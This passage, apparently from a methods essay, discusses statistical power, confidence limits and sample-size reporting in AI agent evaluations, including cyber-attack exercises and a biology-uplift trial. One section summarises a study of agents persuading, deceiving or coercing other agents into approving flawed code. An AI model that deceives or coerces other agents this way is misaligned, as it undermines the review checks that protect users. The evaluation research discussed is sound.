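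*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a later article in a psychology methods journal, argues that other tools serve these purposes better. (Type M errors are errors of magnitude.) Instead of calculating the wrong-sign rate, a researcher can test against a minimum effect. To warn readers about exaggeration, they can report the critical effect or an estimate that corrects for selection. In the running example, the critical effect is 22 points, so any significant estimate will be at least that large. A simple correction finds the true gap at which significant estimates would average the observed value. For an observed gap of 25 points, that true gap is only 7 or 8 points.

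That correction assumes that readers would never have seen a non-significant result. If the evaluator would have published any outcome, the estimates from many such studies are correct on average, and the exaggeration appears only when someone selects the significant ones. An evaluator who commits before the first run to publishing any result therefore avoids much of the exaggeration.

In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* (2016), Gelman writes that he recommends these tools to others but would not typically use them himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes a similar remark from Gelman that the calculations have mainly rhetorical value, and contrasts it with the 2014 article's firm advice to do them both before and after collecting data. On either view,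 the calculations show what happens when readers pay attention only to a noisy study's significant results, but they can't correct an estimate unless somebody knows roughly how large the true effect is.

### Three runs, then forty

Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) saw their early effects shrink in this way when they studied an agent that repairs faults in Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run applications across groups of computers. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, they tested whether the agent does better when it can read reports on similar past incidents. They introduced faults into a test system and scored each repair attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for detecting, diagnosing and fixing the fault without causing new problems. In the control condition, the agent saw no past reports.

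The table shows the average gain from reading past reports, by the number of runs in each condition. A dash means the paper gives no comparison of that size.

| Fault | 3 runs | 20 runs | 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key in a stored credential | about +0.11 | +0.058 | – |
| Processor limit set too low | +0.17 | +0.091 | −0.031 |
| Misconfigured readiness check | about +0.14 | −0.032 | – |
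| Service scaled down to zero copies | +0.41 | – | +0.003 |

Among the estimates from 20 or 40 runs, only the +0.058 for the missing key is statistically significant. Odmark and colleagues give no tests for the three-run estimates. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16, so with three runs in each condition, a gain would need to exceed roughly 0.23 to 0.36 to be significant. The +0.17 would not have been significant. The +0.41 probably would have been, but it arose because the three control runs happened to time out in different ways. In the rerun, both conditions averaged about 0.91, and all 40 runs with past reports scored exactly 0.91.

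Odmark and colleagues reran two of the faults 40 times because the earlier estimates had been borderline or strikingly large. Estimates selected for this reason tend to shrink when repeated, whether or not anyone tested them for significance. But the effect for the missing key persisted in a later experiment with 20 runs per condition, where it was between +0.083 and +0.109 and significant at all three sizes of the archive of past reports. A small early estimate can therefore be roughly right, but nobody could have told from the three-run results which one was.

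For the processor limit, Odmark and colleagues attribute the earlier +0.091 to noise, but some condition probably also differed between the 20-run and 40-run experiments. The average score with past reports barely changed, from 0.682 to 0.689, while the control average rose from 0.592 to 0.720. That rise is more than three times its standard error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A larger sample wouldn't correct for a difference in conditions.

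The 40-run result for this fault is also an informative null result. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.02, which excludes both gains that the smaller samples had suggested. The pooled result from the 20-run experiment is less informative. The average gain across three faults was +0.039, with an interval from about −0.02 to +0.10. This gain is not significant, but the interval does not rule out a benefit as large as the best one in the study.

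These runs cost about $0.50 to $1 each in model fees, so 40 per condition was easy to afford. At $300 a run, the 80 runs for a single fault would use the whole $24,000.

### A null result from a costly trial

A study with human participants can be expensive and still leave a wide interval. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work similar to the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Each participant worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, for a maximum of nearly 24,000 hours across all participants.

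The primary outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that so few completions limited the statistical power. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, an approximate calculation suggests that about 22% would have to succeed with language models, more than three times as many, for their one-sided exact test to have 80% power. The trial's interval rules out language models raising the completion rate by a factor of more than about 2.6, but it doesn't rule out a doubling or a reduction by three quarters.

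The result looks more informative in percentage points. The difference between the groups was −1.4 points, with an interval from roughly −10 to +7, so a large absolute increase is unlikely. Which scale matters depends on the question. An increase of 7 points may seem small to someone deciding whether a typical beginner would benefit, but someone worried about how many people could complete dangerous work would care more about the ratio, since doubling a small success rate doubles that number.

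Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the combined results from all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that language models help at all. The interval for the primary outcome has the same upper limit, but that outcome is completion of the whole core sequence. The 1.4 is a prediction for a hypothetical new task, so it also depends on how the statistical model describes variation between tasks. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis specified in advance, though still a reasonable basis for planning another trial.

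Some of the secondary results also favoured language models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed significance (p = 5.9%). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 2.5%). But this was one of several comparisons, and it excluded people who dropped out or attended less often, so selection may have inflated the difference. The group with language models also got further through the protocols, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 recorded steps. Like partial credit for agents, these intermediate steps give more information than a rare final success, but they don't show that more people could finish the work.

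Hong and colleagues conclude that language models from mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" completion of complex laboratory procedures. This is true of the observed rates, but the primary interval does not rule out a doubling, so it supports the same conclusion about the true effect only if a doubling would not count as substantial. Detecting a 1.4-fold increase from a 6.6% success rate with 80% power would take about 1,200 people in each group, more than 15 times as many as took part.

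## What very small studies can show without a comparison test

An evaluator can ask whether an agent can do a task at all, or how often it succeeds, without comparing two success rates. One valid success shows that the agent can do the task, but no number of failures proves that it can't. Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds.

### One valid success

A single success is enough to show, without any statistical test, that an agent's chance of success is above zero. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) build a method on this in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They recommend giving agents a few long, real-world tasks and studying each run in detail. In their first trial, an agent wrote a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. The single run cost about $1,000. Developing the app accounted for $25 of that, and nearly all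 the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. A person had to step in once for an avoidable reason, because the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials.

That run shows that agents can publish apps almost unaided, which is a useful warning for app store operators. It gives little information about how often they would succeed, since one success in one run is compatible with any success rate above 5% (the one-sided 95% limit). Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such studies can't cleanly rank models, and they recommend reporting success rates per dollar or over many attempts where the budget allows.

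A claim that rests on one success holds only if that success is genuine. Suppose a scorer wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts. An agent that can't do the task will then appear to succeed at least once in 10% of studies with ten runs, and in 63% of studies with 100 runs. Because more runs make a false success more likely, the evaluator has to read the log of the successful run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that reading a small set of logs closely yields more information than paying for additional runs, which is probably right when a claim rests on one success.

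*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where validity is harder to check. AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers that went to blind review at a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The system can therefore write a paper that passes a workshop's review, but how well this shows that the paper is good research depends on how reliable the review was. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones. Here readers know that there were three, and with one success in three attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 1% to 91%.

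### Three completions in ten attempts

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step simulated network attack mentioned earlier. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average.

The exact 95% interval for 3 completions in 10 is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, there would be only about a 2.5% chance of three or more completions in ten, and if it were 65%, there would be the same chance of three or fewer. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals wider than necessary, but the Wilson interval they prefer still runs from 11% to 60%.

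In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. The difference is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37), and its approximate 95% interval runs from −12 to +60 percentage points. The newer version would have needed at least 9 completions for the difference to be significant. To distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 60% with 80% power, AISI would have needed more than 40 attempts with each version.

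Even being first doesn't establish a higher completion rate. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, also had ten attempts and completed none, and the p-value for 3 completions against 0 is 0.21. The average number of steps, 22 against 16, uses more of the information in each attempt, but testing that difference would require knowing how much the number of steps varied between attempts.

The April result still showed that the model can complete this exercise with this token limit, and that its success rate is unlikely to be below about 7%. That may be enough to answer a security question, because even at 7%, someone making ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of completing the exercise at least once. AISI accordingly described the model as "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access. The simulation had no active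 defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

### When every run fails

Suppose an agent fails all n of its runs. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

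upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails all ten runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.74, or about 26%. So an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time could plausibly fail ten times in a row.

For large n, the upper limit is close to 3/n. This is because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is close to 1 − 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this approximation, called the rule of three, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and gives it for more than 30 patients.

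| Runs, all failures | Cost at $300 a run | Upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $900 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | $3,000 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | $9,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 80 | $24,000 | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 300 | $90,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The limit never reaches zero, so even 300 failures leave room for an agent that succeeds once in 150 attempts.

An evaluator can also use the formula to plan a study. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, consider a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that their rate of hearing loss is below 31%. An evaluator who wants to claim with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds less than 10% of the time needs 29 runs that all fail,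 which would cost $8,700. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from a few uneventful cases that a treatment is harmless.

These limits apply only to the conditions tested, so ten failures on one task give no limit for another. If an agent fails both of its runs on each of 20 tasks, the safe limit for its average success rate on tasks of that kind is 14%, counting each task as one observation. Counting all 40 runs as independent would give 7%, which is too low if repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way.

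A newer version of the agent needs its own runs. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other network exercise, which involves industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. By May, a newer version had completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. If the April version also had ten attempts, we can't tell from the counts alone whether the model had improved or the difference was due to chance.

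The token limit matters in the same way. AISI reports that GPT-5.5, when limited to 2.5 million tokens, solved five of the institute's six longest cybersecurity tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For an agent, the corresponding questions are how much effort went into its tools and instructions, whether the scorer would have recognised an unusual solution, and how many runs it had and under what limits. A run that ends because a website blocks automated visitors counts as a failure in the formula, but it reveals little about the agent's ability.

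The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the success rate itself. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. Suppose an agent has failed all ten attempts at a job worth $500, and each further attempt costs $50. If the success rate were at the upper limit of 26%, another attempt would be worth about $130 and look profitable. A Bayesian who began by treating all success rates as equally likely would now expect a rate of 1/12, which makes an attempt worth $42, less than it costs. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, gives a rate of 1/22 and a value of $23. Because such supposedly neutral assumptions can disagree, Winkler and his colleagues recommend using real prior knowledge, which here could include the agent's record on similar tasks.

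When every run succeeds, the formula gives a lower limit on the success rate. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. If those six were a random sample of such tasks, the one-sided 95% lower limit for the share it can solve reliably would be 0.05^(1/6), or 61%.

### Two research papers and five runs

Expert grading can make a study even smaller. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do open-ended AI research, where no program can check the answer. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished conference submission, then asked the submission's authors to review the agent's paper. They call this method shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question. But each evaluation requires days of reviewing by an expert on that exact question, so Kirgis and colleagues studied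 only two papers.

An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 investigated two questions. The first was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The second was how to detect when changes in the data have made a model that predicts from tables unreliable. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and additional money for GPU time. Reviewers gave the resulting papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The study had five runs in all, including two earlier pilots without extended reasoning and a later attempt at the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold.

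The logs show much more than the two scores. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with matters such as a bug in the scaffold and a deadline extension. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The research went badly. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the tabular question rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining 110 hours before its original deadline defending a negative result. The agents' reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and they responded to its criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made the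 opposite mistake and used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

One example is enough to show that agents can do the engineering, and these runs provide it for projects of this kind. The claim that agents can't do the research is much harder to support. Two failures in two attempts give an upper limit of 78% on the success rate. The median forecast in the survey was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, and an agent with that chance on each paper would be rejected both times in 49% of such studies. Counting all five runs as failures would lower the limit to 45%, but the runs share two questions and used different models and settings, and the pilots never went to the original authors for review.

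The close reading adds evidence that the count of two rejections leaves out. The papers weren't near misses, and the agents gave up on promising ideas early in both main runs, while they still had time and money, so bad luck is a less convincing explanation. This interpretation is open to dispute, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and the collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or were locked into their first conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they have released reviews and logs for others to check.

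They list the small sample among the study's limitations. Their statement that the agents did the engineering but struggled with other parts of the research fits what they observed. They also call the results early evidence that current frontier models "cannot solve weeks-long, open-ended AI research questions," which extends the finding to questions and models they didn't test. For example, they did not test Fable 5, because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in AI research.

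### The defence of small samples

Psychology has a tradition of studying very few people, and its defenders don't regard it as a compromise forced by cost. Smith and Little (2018) point out in *Small is beautiful* that Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and that studies of vision often have two or three participants. In these designs, each person completes a great many trials and serves as a separate experiment, so a study with four people who all show the same effect is one experiment and three replications.

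Smith and Little simulated such a study with four participants and 400 response times from each person in each of four conditions. Tests on individual participants detected a real effect more than 90% of the time. A conventional test on the group average did about as well when all four people had the effect, but its power fell to about 30% when some did not. Unlike the group test, the individual tests also showed who had the effect.

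This defence depends on many precise measurements of each unit and on agreement between units. Smith and Little recommend larger samples when researchers want to estimate a population average or can collect only a little data from each individual. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* argues that even expensive testing doesn't excuse low power, because underpowered studies mostly miss true effects and exaggerate those they find. That criticism applies to the comparison of 3 and 6 completions, but not to the claim that a model completed the exercise at all.

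The study by Kirgis and colleagues doesn't meet the requirement for many measurements, because it graded only one attempt at each question. Each step in an attempt depends on the steps before it, so the thousands of steps in a log don't count as separate measurements. Similar failures appeared on two questions and with a second model, which provides some replication. AISI's ten attempts per model come closer to the requirement, but at a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points for ten attempts, compared with 2.5 for 400. At $300 per attempt, 400 attempts would cost $120,000.

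Consistent results are also harder to get across tasks than across people in vision tests. Trained observers give similar results on many visual tests, but the small coding agent described earlier failed most of its tasks on every attempt and solved a few every time. Even a precise measurement of one task can therefore be a poor guide to the next.

The running example's budget could cover a modest small-N design in which two agents each attempt two tasks, 20 times per task. If one agent's success rate on a task is 20% and the other's is 70%, Fisher's exact test would detect the difference about 84% of the time using that task's runs alone. This design would suit a developer who wants to know whether a change to the scaffold fixes two particular failures. If the new version did better on both tasks, the second result would replicate the first, but the developer would still have little evidence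 about a third task.

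## How agent studies report a fixed sample size

Of four studies from 2026 that used a fixed number of runs, three calculated what that number could detect. In three of the four, at least one conclusion goes further than the design allows.

### What the four studies could detect

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, the experiment with trading agents mentioned earlier, 12 teams traded in 3,500 markets. A perfect market ends at a price of 0 or 1, depending on the right answer. The log error of the final price is 0 if the price is correct and 0.69 if it is an uninformative 0.5. Theory predicts that four features do not affect this error: whether agents can post comments, whether their instructions tell them to plan ahead, how long the market lasts, and the starting price. None had a significant effect on the average error.

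The paper gives MDEs for these null results, simulated with the same regression and correction for clustering by team as in the main analysis. The MDE is 0.83 for comments and about 2.0 for duration, while effects of the starting price on the average were not detectable. For the instructions to plan ahead, the paper also looks at the median market. In the hardest type of market, the typical error is 0.69 and the MDE is 0.36, so the study could detect an improvement in the price from 0.5 to about 0.72. In the second-hardest type, the typical error is 0.28 and the MDE is 0.38, so even instructions that removed the typical error entirely would have an effect too small to detect reliably. The paper calls this null result uninformative.

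Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether one agent can persuade, deceive or coerce another into approving something it should reject, such as code with a known security flaw. They ran each of 18 model pairs 100 times in each scenario and condition. They based these numbers on power simulations that assumed 50% more variation than in a small pilot, in case other scenarios varied more.

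The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is 2 points when all pairs and three kinds of review are pooled, and 13 to 25 points for a single pair in one kind of review. A second analysis keeps only runs in which the agent tried the assigned tactic and broke no other instruction, with 40 runs per scenario and condition. For a single pair in an environment with one scenario, no effect below 40 points reaches 80% power, so the table shows "n.d." The correction for 216 tests accounts for much of this, because it raises the multiple of the standard error from 2.80 to about 4.5. With one uncorrected test, the MDE would be about 22 points.

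A lack of money changed what a third study tested. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether a coding agent does better when its instructions state its token limit. They had planned to run the main test with a frontier model on faults in large software projects, but had no budget for cloud computing. A dated amendment moved the main test to 136 short repair tasks, using open models on university computers. Each condition had four runs per task, or 544 runs. The comparison condition had the same token limit, but an unrelated sentence of the same length replaced the one stating it, to separate the effect of the budget information from that of adding any sentence.

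Nabi and colleagues set 10 points as the smallest effect of interest in their registered plan, and a simulation gave at least 80% power to detect it. Agents that knew their limit solved 57.9% of tasks, and the others solved 60.7%. The difference of −2.8 points has a 95% interval from −6.2 to +0.7. Its half-width of about 3.5 points implies a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of about 5 points, half the planned 10. Treating the two sets of 544 runs as independent groups would have given a half-width of 5.8 points, because that calculation ignores the fact that both sets share the same tasks.

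He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, asked whether coding agents build better models of data from a word game when set to a higher reasoning effort. They ran each of 144 combinations of agent, task, scoring metric, effort and training data once. They explain that repeats would be costly, as the most expensive run took more than 70 minutes and $33. Each combination of agent, task and metric has 18 runs, six at each of three effort levels.

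The main text gives no minimum detectable effect (MDE), but the design allows a rough estimate. With 18 runs, a test for a linear trend has 80% power only if quality at the highest and lowest effort levels differs by at least about 1.8 standard deviations of the unexplained variation. Combining the two agents' runs lowers the required difference to about 1.2 standard deviations.

### Conclusions and recurring faults

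| Study | Conclusion in the text | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* | The starting price has little average effect | No significant average effect was found, but the design could not detect one |
| Smith and colleagues | Coercion had no effect in data-protection reviews | Any average effect in these three scenarios is probably within 1.5 points of zero |
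| Nabi and colleagues | Announcing the limit changes nothing that an unrelated sentence does not | The effect is probably between a 6-point loss and a 1-point gain |
| He and colleagues | More effort brings no matching gain in quality | More effort costs more, but its effect on quality is uncertain |

Some studies report an MDE without a smallest effect of interest to compare it with. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* gives the MDE for comments as about 7% of the standard deviation of the error. A few markets ended with prices that gave the wrong answer a probability near 100%, and their errors, of up to 34.5, inflate the standard deviation and make the MDE look smaller. The same MDE is 16% of the average error in the first wave of markets, which was 5.2. The paper doesn't specify how large a change would matter to someone relying on the prices, and Smith and colleagues set no such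 threshold in their power analysis either.

Nabi and colleagues did set a threshold of 10 points, and their interval supports the claim that the effect is smaller than that. However, they don't explain why a smaller loss would be unimportant, and 10 points is a sixth of the comparison group's successes. They correctly state in their limitations section that the result "asserts nothing about exact zero," but they omit this caution from the conclusion. The claim in the abstract also covers other wordings and running updates on the remaining budget, each tested with only 138 runs. Scaling up the main interval gives those results a half-width of 6 or 7 points. One wording scored 6 points below the main comparison group, so the loss could still be more than 10 points.

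Counting runs instead of tasks can greatly understate the MDE for a general claim. The pooled analysis by Smith and colleagues has 21,600 runs per tactic but only six scenarios. Persuasion raised approval by 10, 16 and 27 points in the three kinds of review, each with an interval less than 4 points wide. If those three were a random sample of review settings, the average effect would be 18 points, with an interval from −3 to 39. The 2-point MDE therefore applies to repeats of these scenarios, not to new ones. Smith and colleagues recognize this limit, warning that an agent's ability to influence others doesn't transfer reliably between settings.

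A study's power calculation sometimes applies to a different test from the one that supports its conclusion. Nabi and colleagues registered a hierarchical regression as their primary analysis, but they never estimated it and instead reported results from their planned fallback methods. They don't say which analysis the power simulation used. A mismatch would matter less here than in a 20-task study because the interval is so narrow.

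The mismatch is more serious in the study by He and colleagues. Their strongest result is that a score giving quality and cost equal weight fell with effort for all eight combinations of agent, task and metric, with seven of the declines significant after correction. But higher effort settings use more tokens, so this score can fall even when quality improves. The estimated trend in quality was positive for all four combinations of task and metric, with uncorrected p-values of 0.9% and 3.7% in two of them. The analysis also leaves out four runs, at least one at maximum effort, whose simulations broke the game's rules too often, although such failures are evidence about quality.

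Readers also need to know when the researchers did the power analysis. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* calls its calculation "ex-ante," but it judges the MDEs against error levels observed in the experiment, so at least that part came after the results. That is a legitimate use of an MDE, but it isn't sample-size planning. The paper also uses an MDE to rule out large effects of the instructions to plan ahead, but ruling out effects requires a confidence interval. Nabi and colleagues dated their protocol 5 August 2026, before the main data collection. They kept it in their own archive instead of an external registry, so readers have to trust the date.

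### What reporting standards ask for

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for documenting AI evaluations, asks for a power analysis "or other sample size justification" and for the effect sizes the study can detect. It asks evaluators to explain how they chose the number of runs for the intended analyses and decisions, and whether they justified the significance level. Other items cover multiple comparisons, optional stopping, decisions made in advance, and whether the results are independent or clustered. A budget can count as another justification under this wording, but the item doesn't specify what to report in that case, so Lakens's five points are a useful supplement.

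*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is stricter. It calls for a power analysis with a significance level of 0.5% or lower and, if there are no earlier results, a target effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power takes 167 to 296 observations in each of two groups, which costs about $100,000 to $178,000 at $300 a run. An evaluator with $24,000 can't meet this standard but can still follow the paper's advice to state explicitly when a study lacks the power for a subgroup analysis.

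A third proposal covers red-team evaluations in which testers tried to make a model misbehave but did not succeed. Evaluators using the template in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) report what counts as one trial, the number of trials, the number of responses to each prompt, the equivalent number of independent trials, and the power to detect an effect of a stated minimum size. The template labels this last item "observed power," but it differs from the post-hoc power criticised earlier because the effect size doesn't come from the results.

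Researchers can complete a reporting checklist without telling readers much. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of how clinical language models respond to patients' preferences, follows DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early clinical evaluations of AI. Under sample size, the paper explains that two suitable patient cases were available and defers the power analysis to a larger study, but it doesn't explain what two cases can show.

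A plain sentence about the study's purpose can be more useful. *Bloom* (Jörke, Genç and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial in which 54 people used a fitness app with or without a language-model coach. It says the study "was not designed to establish statistically significant treatment-control differences," and describes the activity data without claiming that the two versions work equally well. A minimum detectable effect (MDE) would also have shown how large an advantage the trial could have missed.

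### A full statement for the 80-run study

The statement below is for the running example, in which a company is deciding whether to replace its current agent and each task is to replicate a different paper. The evaluator dates the statement before the first run.

> On 1 October 2026, we had $24,000 for this study. Pilot runs, which we paid for separately, showed that a run costs about $300, including model fees, computing and grading. The budget therefore covers 80 runs, enough to test two agents twice on each of 20 tasks. We have no other validated tasks, and adding a third agent would cost another $12,000. We want to estimate how far the new agent's average success rate exceeds the current agent's on papers like these 20. For each task, we will subtract the current agent's average from the new agent's, then apply a two-sided paired t test at the 5% level to the 20 differences. We will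 make no other comparison. The study has 14% power to detect a true lead of 10 points, 40% for 20 points, 72% for 30 and 92% for 40. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is 33 points, assuming that success rates average 50% and vary evenly across tasks, and that the agents' success rates have a correlation of 0.5. Under other plausible assumptions, it is between 28 and 47 points. We expect the 95% interval to extend about 23 points to either side of the estimate. Switching agents pays for itself if the new agent leads by 10 points. The study can't reliably detect a lead that small, but it can still improve our decision. We consider a true lead of 0 and one of 25 points equally likely. If we switch only when the observed lead exceeds 10 points, our expected gain rises from $25,000 without the study to $59,000, an increase of $34,000, which is more than the study costs. We will not conclude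 that the agents are equally good, because even an observed lead of zero would have a 90% interval extending 19 points to either side. Nor will we conclude from a non-significant result that the lead is below 33 points. We will claim that the new agent's lead is large enough to pay for switching only if the whole 95% interval is above 10 points, which requires an observed lead of about 34. We will not draw conclusions about subgroups of tasks, other scaffolds or other token limits. We will publish every run, whatever the result.

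The MDE is 33 points instead of 31 because the statement uses the t distribution, as the planned test does. The low end of the range assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the agents. The high end assumes that there is no correlation and that repeated runs of a task always end the same way. The range differs from the 27 to 49 points given earlier because this study makes only one comparison and its tasks come from separate papers.

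The expected gain comes from the earlier cost figures. Each point of lead is worth $10,000 and switching costs $100,000, so the company gains $150,000 from switching if the true lead is 25 points and loses $100,000 if it is zero. The observed lead exceeds 10 points in about 91% of studies in the first case and 19% in the second. A company with different beliefs might find that the study isn't worth its price, and it can check this using the numbers in the statement.

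A weak report of the same study, written after the results, might read:

> Our budget allowed 40 runs per agent. A power analysis showed that this sample size gives 80% power to detect an effect of d = 0.63, so it was adequate. The new agent succeeded in 60% of runs and the current agent in 40%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.07), so we conclude that the agents perform comparably.

| Weak report | Full statement | Why the difference matters |
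|---|---|---|
| "Budget constraints" | Total budget, price per run and date | Readers can check that the money covered 80 runs and that the evaluator didn't stop early because of the results |
| 40 observations per group | 20 tasks, with one difference per task | Two runs on one task are not independent, and both agents share the tasks |
| No population of tasks | Papers like these 20 | Readers know how far the result is meant to apply |
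| One effect size, in standard deviations | Power at four leads, in percentage points | Readers can find the chance of detecting the lead they care about |
| No assumptions | Assumed success rates and correlation, with a range of MDEs | Readers can see how much the MDE depends on guesses |
| "Adequate" sample size | A 10-point lead matters, and power to detect it is 14% | The study would usually miss a lead that justifies switching |
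| No expected precision | An interval of 23 points to either side | Readers know beforehand that the estimate will be rough |
| "Perform comparably" | Ruled out in advance | With the planned standard error, the interval would run from −3 to 43 points, which includes leads far above 10 |

After the runs, the evaluator adds the observed lead, its interval and the achieved standard error. The evaluator leaves the planned figures unchanged so that readers can see whether the study was as sensitive as planned.
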